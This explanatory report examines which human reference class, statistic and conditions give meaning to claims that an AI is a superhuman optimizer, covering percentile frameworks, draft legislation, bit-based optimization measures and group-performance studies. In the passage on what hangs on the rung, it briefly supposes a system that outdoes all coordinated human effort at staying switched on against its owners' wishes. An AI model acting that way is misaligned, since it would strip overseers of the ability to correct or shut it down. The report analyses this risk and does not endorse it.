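# Choosing the human baseline for claims that an AI system is a superhuman optimizer

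## What is claimed when a system is called a superhuman optimizer?

An optimizer is a system whose choices push outcomes towards ones that rank higher on some objective. A chess engine picks moves that lead to wins, and a forecasting program picks probabilities that keep its error low. People and organisations are also optimizers when they pursue a goal with some success. Researchers call an AI system superhuman when it does some task better than people do, so a superhuman optimizer gets better results on an objective than people get. But "people" can mean anything from a schoolchild to a national laboratory with thousands of staff, and a system can beat the schoolchild without coming anywhere near the laboratory.

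The reference class is the set of people, groups or institutions that someone chooses to compare the system with. The human baseline is the measured score of that class under stated conditions of time, tools, information and pay. Some theorists also measure optimization power on its own, in bits, by how improbable a result that good would be by default, but a claim about humans requires a human score for comparison.

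### Four unstated parts

The claim "This system is superhuman" is incomplete without an objective, a reference class, conditions and a statistic. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the objective was points in a chess match, and the reference class was one person, the reigning world champion. The conditions were six games at tournament speed, and the statistic was the match total. With these four details specified, the claim is true and fairly modest. Those six games could not have established the much broader claim that computers were now better than humans at chess.

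A little notation helps. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, treats a task as a collection of instances (particular mazes, particular games) drawn from some distribution, and defines a system's performance on an instance as its expected score there. Average that over the distribution and call the result Ψ. Then, for a system π and a reference class R, the claim is

Ψ(π) > T{Ψ(h) : h in R}

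where h runs over the members of R, T is the statistic that turns their many scores into one number, and both sides face the same objective under the same conditions. T might be the mean, a percentile or the maximum. It can't be the pooled score, the share of tasks that at least one member solved, because that requires a record of who solved which problem and not just everyone's average.

Whether a system counts as superhuman can depend entirely on the choice of T. Suppose ten mathematicians work separately on a hundred problems. On average they solve 40 each, the best of them solves 65, and 90 of the problems are solved by at least one of the ten. A system that solves 70 beats the average and the best individual but is 20 problems short of the pooled score. A gap of this kind decided the verdict in practice when the research group Epoch AI had teams of mathematicians work on its FrontierMath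 problems.

Defining the objective also requires deciding which instances count. Burden imagines a version of Deep Blue that defeats a world champion and then loses to an amateur, and asks whether it is "good at chess". It is if its results are averaged over games against grandmasters, but perhaps not if they are averaged over games against everybody. A test can also be too easy to separate the strongest entrants, so that two with quite different abilities both score 99%. A claim to have passed the human baseline on such a test may mean only that the system and the humans both scored near the maximum.

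Tools are the obvious difficulty in setting the test conditions. Psychologists usually restrict them when they test people, while a modern AI system may come with search, a code interpreter and other AI systems it can use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) argues for testing the whole system, tools included, because developers often don't disclose the parts and outsiders may be unable to separate them. The paper concedes that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

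### The ladder of reference classes

The reference classes in common use form a rough ladder.

| Rung | Who is in it | What it takes to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | A representative sample of some population | Scoring above the sample's mean or median |
| Trained expert | People qualified in the task | Scoring above a stated share of practitioners |
| Champion | The best individual available | Winning a match, or beating the top score |
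| Team | Several people working on the same task | Beating their joint or combined result |
| Institution | An organisation with staff, records, tools and procedures | Matching its whole output, checking included, and then exceeding it |
| Market | Everyone who trades on a question, weighted by the money they put in | Improving on the price |
| Humanity as a whole | All people, with their institutions and stored knowledge | Beating the best that any coordinated human effort could do |

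Lower human baselines are easier to measure than the highest one, the combined ability of humanity. Researchers can recruit a few hundred adults and test them, but nobody has ever tested humanity as a whole, so any claim that a system exceeds it rests on an estimate of what people could do if they organised themselves for the task.

The rungs don't form a strict order, so a system that beats one has not necessarily beaten everything below it. Groups often do better than their members, but a committee can also do worse than its best member. Suppose three people answer yes-or-no questions by majority vote. One is right 90% of the time, the other two are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least two of them are right, which happens 79.2% of the time. The committee is more than ten points less accurate than its expert because the other two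 can outvote the expert. If all three members are right 70% of the time, the same rule raises the group's accuracy to 78.4%.

A system with 85% accuracy would beat the first committee but lose to one of its members. Reporting only the comparison with the committee would make the system sound better than it is, even though "team" is two rungs above "expert" in the table. Markets have the same weakness, since a price set by a few careless traders may be worse than the judgement of one careful outsider. A claim therefore has to name the rung, the group, and how the group combined its answers.

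### Where well-known definitions put the bar

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize the stronger senses of "superhuman". Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, defines his subject as an intellect that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest", without specifying which humans he means. His fourth chapter, on how fast a machine might pass from human level to something far beyond it, is more precise and distinguishes three levels. The "human baseline" is the effective intellectual ability of a representative adult who has the information sources and technological aids available in developed countries. (This is a notional level in a diagram, whereas elsewhere in this report a human baseline is a measured score.) The "civilization baseline" is the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. "Strong superintelligence" is far above the civilization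 baseline.

So Bostrom's scheme leaves a wide gap between matching one person and matching human civilization. He also fixes the human baselines at their levels in 2014, when he was writing. Fixed baselines are better for tracking the growth of machines over decades. But people keep acquiring better tools, including AI, so a machine could surpass the civilization of 2014 while still trailing the civilization of its own time. Judging whether humans could still compete with a system therefore requires a baseline that is updated as human capabilities improve.

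Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI framework uses percentiles to rate AI systems against people. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability.) An "Emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while "Superhuman" means outperforming 100% of humans. Skilled adults are those who have the skill being tested, so a test of English writing compares the system only with people literate and fluent in English. The framework applies the same levels to narrow systems and rates Deep Blue as Virtuoso, one level below Superhuman, even though it beat Kasparov.

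Even the top level compares the system only with individuals, though. Percentiles rank people one at a time, so outperforming 100% of them means that the system would beat each person individually. It doesn't imply that the system would beat ten of them working together for a year. Any scale built on percentiles of people stops at the champion and doesn't cover the four rungs above.

In DeepMind's 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of finishing high school in the United States. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would test the systems and the people on the same tasks, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. For each faculty, they calculate the share of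 the sample that the system outperforms. A system above the median on all ten can match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in it.

That 99th percentile differs from the one in Levels of AGI. Suppose a specialty employs one adult in ten thousand. A representative sample of a thousand adults has about a 90% chance of including no specialists, so a system could outscore 99% of the sample, or all of it, while every working specialist outscored the system. This matters a lot for specialised problem solving, but little for basic faculties such as attention, in which few people specialise professionally. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability.

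They also consider a stricter test, in which the system must reach the highest score in the sample on every faculty, and observe that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. Unlike a mean, which uses everyone's results, a maximum depends on one person, who may have had an unusually good day. It also tends to rise with the number of people tested, so the standard set by "better than the best human we tested" depends partly on sample size. The best of *n* people drawn at random stands, on average, above a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of the population, which is about 99% for a hundred people and 99.99% for ten thousand.

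Another group, including the AI researchers Dan Hendrycks and Yoshua Bengio, sets the bar for AGI at the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult", according to AI Safety Newsletter's *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms*. That standard is slightly above a high-school education and well below expertise in every field.

### The comparison in draft law

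Legislators have begun to write such comparisons into bills, where a vague reference class could lead to someone's imprisonment. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Their one-page summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it shows, or could easily be modified to show, capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" over a broad range of domains or tasks. The second is that it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

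The first alternative has no stated reference class, percentile or test conditions. "Human" could mean a typical adult, which sets a low bar, the leading expert in each domain, which sets a far higher one, or humanity's combined ability, which is Bostrom's civilization baseline. The word "match" also matters, because a system exactly level with people would meet the summary's definition but not two other reported wordings. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports the definition as a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, and Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that uses "surpass". According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, a 2025 Senate bill used almost the same comparison as the summary, matching or exceeding human intelligence across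 most cognitive tasks, to define AGI rather than superintelligence.

In the second alternative the opponent is clear. To disempower humanity, a system would have to overcome everyone, including governments and armies, while they resisted, which is the most demanding human baseline. But meeting either alternative is enough for a system to count as superintelligent, so in practice the less demanding one would decide most cases.

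The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), which is critical of the bill, quotes the first as the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Acceleration is also a comparison, in this case with the pace research institutions would keep without the system. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently progressed, on tasks with clear specifications, at roughly double the pace it had found for March 2024 to October 2025, and it attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Reason notes that whether a doubling counts as "greatly" is debatable. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump has said he will call AI in general "superintelligence"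 because "artificial" makes it sound fake, a usage that involves no comparison with humans.

### An older problem of the same kind

Choosing a human baseline for an AI system resembles the "reference class problem" in probability theory. In the nineteenth century, the logician John Venn pointed out that any individual belongs to indefinitely many classes. A fifty-year-old man with tuberculosis can be classed by his age, his disease or his town, and each class gives a different probability that he dies within ten years. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but narrower classes have fewer members, so the statistics become less reliable as the class comes to resemble the individual. Comparisons between people and machines involve the same trade-off, because the most demanding class, the best few people alive at exactly this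 task, also has the fewest members to measure. In both cases, even correct figures for every class would not determine which class to use. The choice is easier to handle for AI systems because an evaluator can publish comparisons with several classes, while an insurer has to quote the man a single price.

### What hangs on the rung

A system that beats one expert changes what that expert's work is worth. A hospital or a bank can use it much as it would use a gifted colleague, and a second expert, a review board or a regulator with a month to investigate can still catch its mistakes. Each stronger human baseline the system beats removes some of those checks. If it outperforms every coordinated human effort at some objective, people can't do better by trying harder or by organising. That is welcome if the objective is designing a vaccine, but if it is winning a war, or staying switched on when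 its owners want it off, people could not reliably stop the system.

Bostrom notes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Humans gained this power through what they can do together, even though an unarmed person would lose a fight with a gorilla. The number of copies of an AI system matters too. A hundred thousand copies of a program no better than one competent analyst may matter more to a government than a single machine that beats the best analyst alive, but testing one copy of each against one person would rank the single machine higher.

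## How is optimization power measured, and where does a baseline enter?

Measuring optimization power in bits seems to avoid the choice of a reference class, because the formula does not refer to people. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this measure in two 2008 essays, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. His idea is that a strong optimizer hits small targets. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a car's atoms would make anything that drives, so a working car is evidence that some process steered the result.

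The calculation ranks all possible outcomes by the optimizer's own preferences and finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one the optimizer achieved. The score is minus the base-2 logarithm of that fraction, so it rises by one bit each time the fraction halves. If there are 2^20 possible outcomes (about a million) and the optimizer gets the 1,024th best, then 1,024 outcomes, or 2^10, are at least as good. The fraction is 2^10/2^20 = 2^−10, so the score is 10 bits. The best outcome would score 20 bits and the worst would score zero.

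### The default distribution is a baseline

Counting outcomes in this way treats them all as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of ways to quantify optimization, replaces the count with a default distribution, meaning the probabilities of the outcomes if the optimizer did not act, or acted at random. The score of an outcome x is then

bits(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

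where P is the default probability. An action with uncertain results gets the average score of the outcomes it may lead to.

The choice of default can change the score greatly. Suppose the 2^20 outcomes are delivery routes, and a program finds one of the best 1,024. The program scores 10 bits against a route picked at random, 2 bits against a driver who sticks to the main roads and does as well one day in four, and 1 bit against an experienced courier who does as well one day in two. The program's route is the same in all three cases, and the driver and the courier are already human baselines.

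Even a default without people in it has to be chosen. In *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), Alex Altair asks whether "in the absence of" an optimizer means that the machine is gone or that it is present but idle. When a reader suggested replacing the machine's output with random noise, Altair objected that random output can be very destructive. A car with random controls jerks around and hits things, while a car that does nothing stays where it is. If random controls leave the car undamaged one time in ten, a program that keeps it parked scores 3.3 bits against random controls and zero against inaction.

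Yudkowsky observed that people use a human baseline in their judgements without noticing. A solution that a chimpanzee or a snail would find very hard to reach can look obvious to a person. The person gives it a high probability from the start and credits only solutions that, in Yudkowsky's words, "would take us some effort". He thinks this is one reason people said that AI had made no progress. A program might score thousands of bits against a baseline of noise, but only about 0.01 bits against a human baseline if 99% of people would do at least as well.

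### What blind repetition buys

A single random draw from the default distribution also scores 1.44 bits on average by luck, without any optimization, if there are so many outcomes that ties don't matter. The score in bits is −log₂ q, where q is the probability of an outcome at least as good as the one drawn. Because q is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that −ln q exceeds some value t is e^−t. This is the exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and dividing that mean by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to 1.44 bits.

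Now take the best of N independent draws, which is the largest of N exponential quantities. It may help to picture N light bulbs that last a year on average and don't wear with age. The first fails after 1/N of a year on average, the next after a further 1/(N − 1), and so on, until the last bulb burns alone for a full year. The expected life of the last survivor is the sum of those waits, which is the harmonic number H_N:

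average bits for the best of N draws = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)/ln 2 = H_N/ln 2

Blind search averages 4.2 bits with ten draws, 10.8 with a thousand and 20.8 with a million. Doubling the number of draws adds only about one bit, because the Nth harmonic number, H_N, is close to ln N + 0.58. Blind search would need roughly 7 × 10^29 draws to average 100 bits.

Putting N = 1,000 into this formula is a poor way to estimate what a thousand people can do, because each draw starts from nothing, whereas people can start from what others have already found. Yudkowsky makes the same point about evolution in *Optimization*. Shaking a box of atoms will not produce a rabbit, but natural selection keeps helpful chance mutations and adds to them.

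A puzzle with twenty on-off switches, each with one correct setting, shows the size of the difference. A searcher who resets all twenty at random each time needs about a million tries on average. A searcher who can see how many are right, flips one at a time and keeps each improvement needs at most twenty flips. This gain depends on seeing partial success. A combination lock gives no such feedback, so a team that shares its list of failed combinations only about halves the expected number of tries. Research usually lies in between, since a failed experiment may still rule out a theory or leave behind a useful instrument.

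This also makes it hard to say whose optimization power a score measures. In the discussion under *Optimization*, a reader said he might build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but perhaps only a litter on a desert island. Yudkowsky replied that one crew of people isn't enough to build a nuclear power plant, because "it takes an economy and a history of science". Crediting all the bits to the crew that builds the plant would overstate what that crew could do alone.

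### Objections to the score

How rarely an outcome would occur by chance is a poor guide to how hard it is to produce. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) compared two tasks, each with an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can produce one. In the second, the digits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so a song scores fewer bits, although composing one is much harder.

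Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because a person finds the short program without apparent effort. Someone who could only submit random strings to a black box would find it the harder of the two. Another reader answered that the first task would again be much easier if the black box gave a graded score. Feedback is often graded in practice, so the objection seems sound as a point about difficulty. Yudkowsky accepts something close to this, since he wants to build the human sense of "impressiveness" out of bits and other ingredients, and doesn't equate impressiveness with bits.

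The score also depends on how someone divides the outcomes. If a car either works or doesn't, and the two count as equally likely, a working car scores 1 bit. If someone instead lists a thousand ways of being broken as separate outcomes, each as likely as the working car, the same car scores about 10 bits. Basing the default distribution on observed frequencies removes this freedom, but nobody has those frequencies for most large problems.

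Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) describes a hypothetical AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and concludes that it "is not one to fear". Commenters defended the measure by arguing that some problems leave little room for improvement. If half of all solutions already achieve 99% of the possible value, one bit of optimization is enough to reach that level, and another hundred bits can add at most 1%. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it also means that a large lead in bits may make almost no practical difference.

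The same discussion addressed the objection that the formula leaves out time and computing power. Exhaustive search, which tries every possibility, gets the highest score if it is allowed to finish. Armstrong answered that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and deadline. An AI that will be destroyed in a year gets nothing from a search that takes a thousand years. This answers the objection, but the same program then has different scores for ten minutes and ten years, so a score is incomplete unless the time and computing power are stated.

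### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky's first remedy, in *Optimization*, was to divide optimization power by the resources used. He wanted to measure intelligence, which he defined as efficient optimization, and by that standard evolution is stupid. It produced butterflies, which human engineers could not yet build, but took billions of years and a planet's worth of organisms.

Dividing bits by the number of draws gives odd results, though. A single random draw averages 1.44 bits, while the best of a thousand draws averages 10.8 bits, or about 0.011 bits per draw. By this measure, a single draw is more than a hundred times as efficient as a search that gets a far better result.

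The economist Robin Hanson objected to the division too, and proposed a production function, which relates output to the various inputs. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky conceded that "divide by resources" was handwaving. He compared a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion arithmetic operations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get the same number of bits per operation, but he thought the second was probably better designed. Blind search is consistent with his view, since doubling the draws would have raised a blind searcher only from 40 bits to about 41.

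Yudkowsky was willing to accept a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Some pairs then have no ranking, because one system is better on a small budget and the other on a large one. Budget curves, which plot performance against resources spent, show where the two cross. He still worried about the exchange rate between inputs in production functions. Market prices can convert hours of labour into computing time, but they reflect the judgement of the people who trade, which makes them an awkward measure of how intelligent the economy itself is.

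### Counting the size of the gain

The original measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so the second best of three gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviews attempts to use utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is. But a utility scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every utility, or doubling them all, leaves the preferences unchanged, so neither should affect the score.

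One proposal measures each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome, then calculates the share of the default expected total that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This removes the effect of the utility scale's arbitrary zero and unit, but it makes the score depend on the worst outcome listed, even if that outcome can never happen. For example, if three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 4 and 8, achieving the best gives a share of 8/12, or 0.58 bits. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 changes the share to 1,008/3,012, or 1.58 bits.

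The researcher John Wentworth turned utilities into a probability distribution, so that raising expected utility is the same as shortening the average description of the outcome. The score in bits then equals the gain in utility, so doubling the utility scale doubles the score. Altair had tried measuring how fast expected utility grows relative to its current size, but that rate depends on where the utility scale puts zero. None of these measures gives a usable unit for how far a machine is ahead of people.

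### Averaging over every environment

A bit score concerns one problem at a time. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a single score for an agent's performance across every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward there, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

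The formula contains no human score, but its weights decide which agent ranks higher. Suppose there are only two environments, and one agent scores 0.9 at chess and 0.2 in a maze, while another scores 0.5 in both. The chess specialist ranks higher only if chess has more than 3/7 of the weight. With their own weights, Legg and Hutter place Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, because the learner earns some reward in many simple environments and Deep Blue only plays chess. They leave the human rank open. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, and Legg and Hutter suggest that people may not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

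Most of the weight goes to simple environments. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. An agent could therefore be far better than people at the complicated problems people care about and score almost no higher for it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

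K, the length of the shortest program, also depends on the choice of reference machine that runs the program. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, which Legg and Hutter counted in their favour. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that it can nevertheless change the ranking of agents. Leike and Hutter put nearly all the weight on an environment that gives zero reward forever after one agent's first move and the maximum reward after any other first move. That agent then scores close to zero, even if it is AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score under the original weights. By a related construction, any policy a computer can follow, including "do nothing", can score as close to the maximum as one likes.

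A natural reference machine might rule out these contrived weights, but Leike and Hutter report that the search for one has failed so far. Requiring the machine to be easy to simulate on an older one only moves the choice to the older one. The score also can't be computed exactly, so a practical test has to approximate it, as Legg and Veness (2011) did in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Anyone who claims that a system has more universal intelligence than people has to choose the weights and then measure people under them.

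### Counting equally good people

A rival scale explicitly includes people in the formula by measuring how rare it is for a person to do at least as well as the machine. In bits, this is Yudkowsky's formula with the results of randomly chosen people as the default distribution. A performance that one person in 1,024 can match or beat is worth 10 bits.

*What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, an August 2026 blog post, applies this to mathematics, where competitions publish their results. It compares the number of US students who reach each level in a year with a birth cohort of about 4.1 million, then uses the bell curve to convert that rarity to an equivalent IQ. The last column of the table gives the same rarities in bits.

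| Level reached | US students a year | Rarity | "Math-IQ" | First AI system | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying for the AIME, a national invitational exam | about 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 | OpenAI's o1 (2024) | 9.2 |
| Place on the team for the International Mathematical Olympiad | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 | AlphaProof (2024) | 19.4 |
| Olympiad gold medal | about 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 | Gemini Deep Think (2025) | 19.6 |
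| Olympiad perfect score | about 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 | Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note 3.0 (2026) | 22.9 |

The two Chinese systems in the last row scored 42 out of 42 in July 2026, under the same official grading as the human contestants. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that month that seven of the 666 contestants also had perfect scores. A perfect score therefore has a rarity of about 1 in 95, or 6.6 bits, among the contestants, compared with 22.9 bits when the baseline is a US birth cohort. The larger figure treats everyone who never trained for the Olympiad as having tried and failed. It also leaves out adult mathematicians, since the contest is for school students. The systems tied with seven teenagers, and because 42 is the maximum, the result can't show whether the systems could have done better.

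Even with better tests, the scale would have a ceiling. About eight billion people are alive, so the best of them is one in eight billion, which is about 33 bits, or an IQ of roughly 195 on the same bell curve. Any system that beats that person gets either no score or an infinite one, whether it is slightly ahead or far ahead. These bits are also a different unit from bits measured against random noise. An ordinary letter to a friend would score hundreds of bits against random typing and perhaps one bit against other letter-writers.

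Even below the ceiling, rarity doesn't measure how much better one performer is than another. The best person in the world is one in eight billion and the second best is two in eight billion, so they are exactly one bit apart, however large or small the difference in their performance. Handicaps, where the stronger side gives up material or time until the contest is even, come closer to measuring that difference. Like the percentile scales, rarity also leaves out groups. Including them would require a human-equivalent group size, the smallest group of a stated kind that does as well as the AI system, and finding that size requires testing groups.

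*What AI scores* also describes a test, suggested by a friend of its author, for systems beyond the ceiling. An AI would count as superintelligent if it could write questions that no human expert could answer with existing tools, but whose answers were easy to check once revealed. One reader replied that such questions can be easy to make. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles data in a way that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse, so anyone can pick a secret password, publish its hash and ask for the password. The person who wrote the question knows the answer without being any better than others at finding it.

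### Efficiency relative to an observer

Yudkowsky later described a comparison that needs no unit. In *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article for the website Arbital, he calls an agent efficient relative to an observer, in some domain, if the observer can't systematically predict its errors. For estimates, this means the observer can't tell in which direction they are wrong. For actions, it means the agent's strategy serves its own goals at least as well as any strategy the observer can think of. A share price is efficient in the first sense for most investors. It will often turn out too high or too low, but they can't say beforehand which.

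Efficiency is a stricter test than winning on average. A chess program might beat a champion by a wide margin over a hundred games and still have a recurring weakness in one kind of endgame that the champion can spot. Such a program would be superhuman by match score but not efficient relative to the champion. But efficiency allows ties. A program that plays perfect noughts and crosses is efficient relative to any observer, however intelligent, because nobody can find a better move.

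The observer serves as the baseline, as the default distribution does in the bit measure, and it can be a group of people. A program may be efficient relative to each of ten analysts working alone, yet have a flaw that they could find by combining their partial observations.

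## How much better are groups of people than their members?

A group can outscore all its members even if they never talk to each other, as the ten mathematicians in the earlier example did with their pooled score of 90. Psychologists call a group nominal if its members work separately and a researcher combines their results afterwards. In an interacting group, the members work on the task together. Researchers can use arithmetic to predict what a nominal group will score, so they can tell how much talking helps or hurts an interacting group.

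### Counting the solvers

Suppose each person has a probability p of solving a problem, and k people try it separately. They all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

P(at least one solves it) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 10%, the result is 34% for four people, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty. The gains shrink because each new person solves more problems that someone has already solved and fewer that no one has. The tenth person adds 3.9 percentage points and the twentieth adds 1.4. If p is only 1%, ten people reach 9.6%, and it takes 459 people to reach 99%.

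The formula assumes independence, meaning that one person's failure doesn't make the next person's failure more likely. But people who learned from the same textbooks tend to get stuck in the same places. Suppose each person has a 20% chance of solving each problem in half of a set, and nobody can solve the other half. The average person solves 10% of the set, so the formula gives 88% for twenty people. Their actual pooled score would be about 49%, and adding more people could never raise it above 50%.

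Somebody also has to recognise the right answer, which is easy with a "eureka" problem because the solution is obvious once found. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, applied the formula to a 1932 experiment by Marjorie Shaw. She gave three transport puzzles to students in a social psychology class, 21 of whom worked alone while others worked in five groups of four.

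| Puzzle | Solved alone | Solved by groups | Formula's prediction for four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous husbands and their wives crossing a river | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals crossing a river | 0 of 21 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0% |
| Tower of Hanoi with three discs | 2 of 21 (10%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 33% |

Shaw credited the groups' success to personal interaction, since members caught each other's mistakes. But on the first and third puzzles, the formula predicts most of the gap between individuals and groups even if the four members never speak. Lorge and Solomon calculated that chance could easily explain the rest. On the second puzzle, chance would produce such a large gap only about 3% of the time. But there were only five groups, and two of them solved everything while two solved nothing, which might only mean that the able students happened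 to be placed together.

Lorge and Solomon also showed how a group could do better than the formula predicts without any member becoming more able. Suppose the first puzzle has two stages, and 15% of people can do both, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither. A group of four then succeeds 61% of the time, because one member can solve the first stage and another the second. Lorge and Solomon chose those percentages to fit Shaw's result of 60%, so the match is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible for any problem that breaks into parts.

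### Averages and shared errors

Numerical estimates call for a different calculation, because a group can average them without anyone knowing which is closest. If each person's error has variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors spread) and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, then for n people

variance of the average error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

The formula follows from adding the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, then dividing by n². Adding more people shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first, so the variance can never fall below ρσ².

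Even a small correlation between people's errors limits how much averaging their estimates can help. If each person's estimate is typically off by 10 units and the errors are independent, averaging a hundred estimates reduces the typical error to 1 unit. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging reduces the typical error to 5.3 units with ten people, 4.6 with a hundred, and about 4.5 with a million, which is no better than five people with independent errors. Averaging does not reduce a bias that everyone shares.

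AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016), a survey of evidence on group performance, cites a 1924 experiment by Gordon in which people estimated an object's weight. The group averages were more accurate than the individual estimates, and larger groups did better than smaller ones. Mathematically, the squared error of a group's average is never larger than the members' mean squared error, but some members can still be more accurate than the average. If the true weight is 100 and three people say 90, 104 and 121, their average is 105, which is more accurate than two of the estimates but less accurate than 104.

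### What talking adds and what it costs

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner gave a name to the amount by which real groups fall short. If we know a group's resources and what the task demands, we can estimate the most it could achieve, which is its potential productivity. *Process loss* is whatever the group fails to turn into results, as *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks* sets out:

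actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

The best a group can do depends on the task. Four people pulling a rope can pull at most with their combined strength. Four people solving a one-step puzzle can at most match their best member, and four climbers on one rope can go no faster than the slowest of them. A group that only equals its best member may therefore have reached its full potential or fallen far short of it.

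Brainstorming is the best-documented case of process loss. Alex Osborn, who popularised the method, claimed that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block tested this in 1958 by having people brainstorm for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. They then pooled the ideas of four people who had worked alone, counting duplicates once. These nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) counted 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, all with pairs, found no difference. The evidence on quality is weaker. Nominal groups had higher total quality, but that mostly tracks the number of ideas, and the results were mixed for average quality and for the number of good ideas.

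Diehl and Stroebe suspected that the cause was "production blocking", the rule that only one person talks at a time. To test this, they gave 60 psychology students, in sets of four, 15 minutes to suggest ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some of the students sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when another member of their set was speaking.

| Condition | Different ideas per four people |
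|---|---|
| Face-to-face group | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing each other | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, not hearing each other | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | 102.7 |
| Alone | 106.0 |

Having to wait for a turn roughly halved the output, even when nobody could hear anybody else. Each condition had only three sets of students, so the figures are rough, but the gap is very large. A lack of speaking time can't explain it, because the face-to-face groups talked for only 73% of the session. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people who must remember an idea until their turn may stop developing new ones, or that people in groups feel less pressure to fill the time. Fear of criticism and free riding on others' efforts had smaller effects in their other experiments.

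Whether a group outperforms individuals can also depend on whether one counts elapsed time or person-minutes. In 1952 Taylor and Faust had individuals, pairs and groups of four play Twenty Questions. The groups solved problems faster but used more person-minutes per solution than individuals did. Groups of four did no better than pairs. A company with an urgent problem might reasonably prefer a group, but one paying by the hour would do better with people working separately.

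But some groups do beat their best members. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues tested this with code-breaking problems in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006). Ten letters stood for ten numbers, and on each trial the solvers proposed an equation in letters, received the answer in letters, guessed part of the code and learned whether the guess was right. The study involved 760 students (Jarrett, *Three-person groups best for problem-solving*, 2006). Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone, and they proposed more complex equations.

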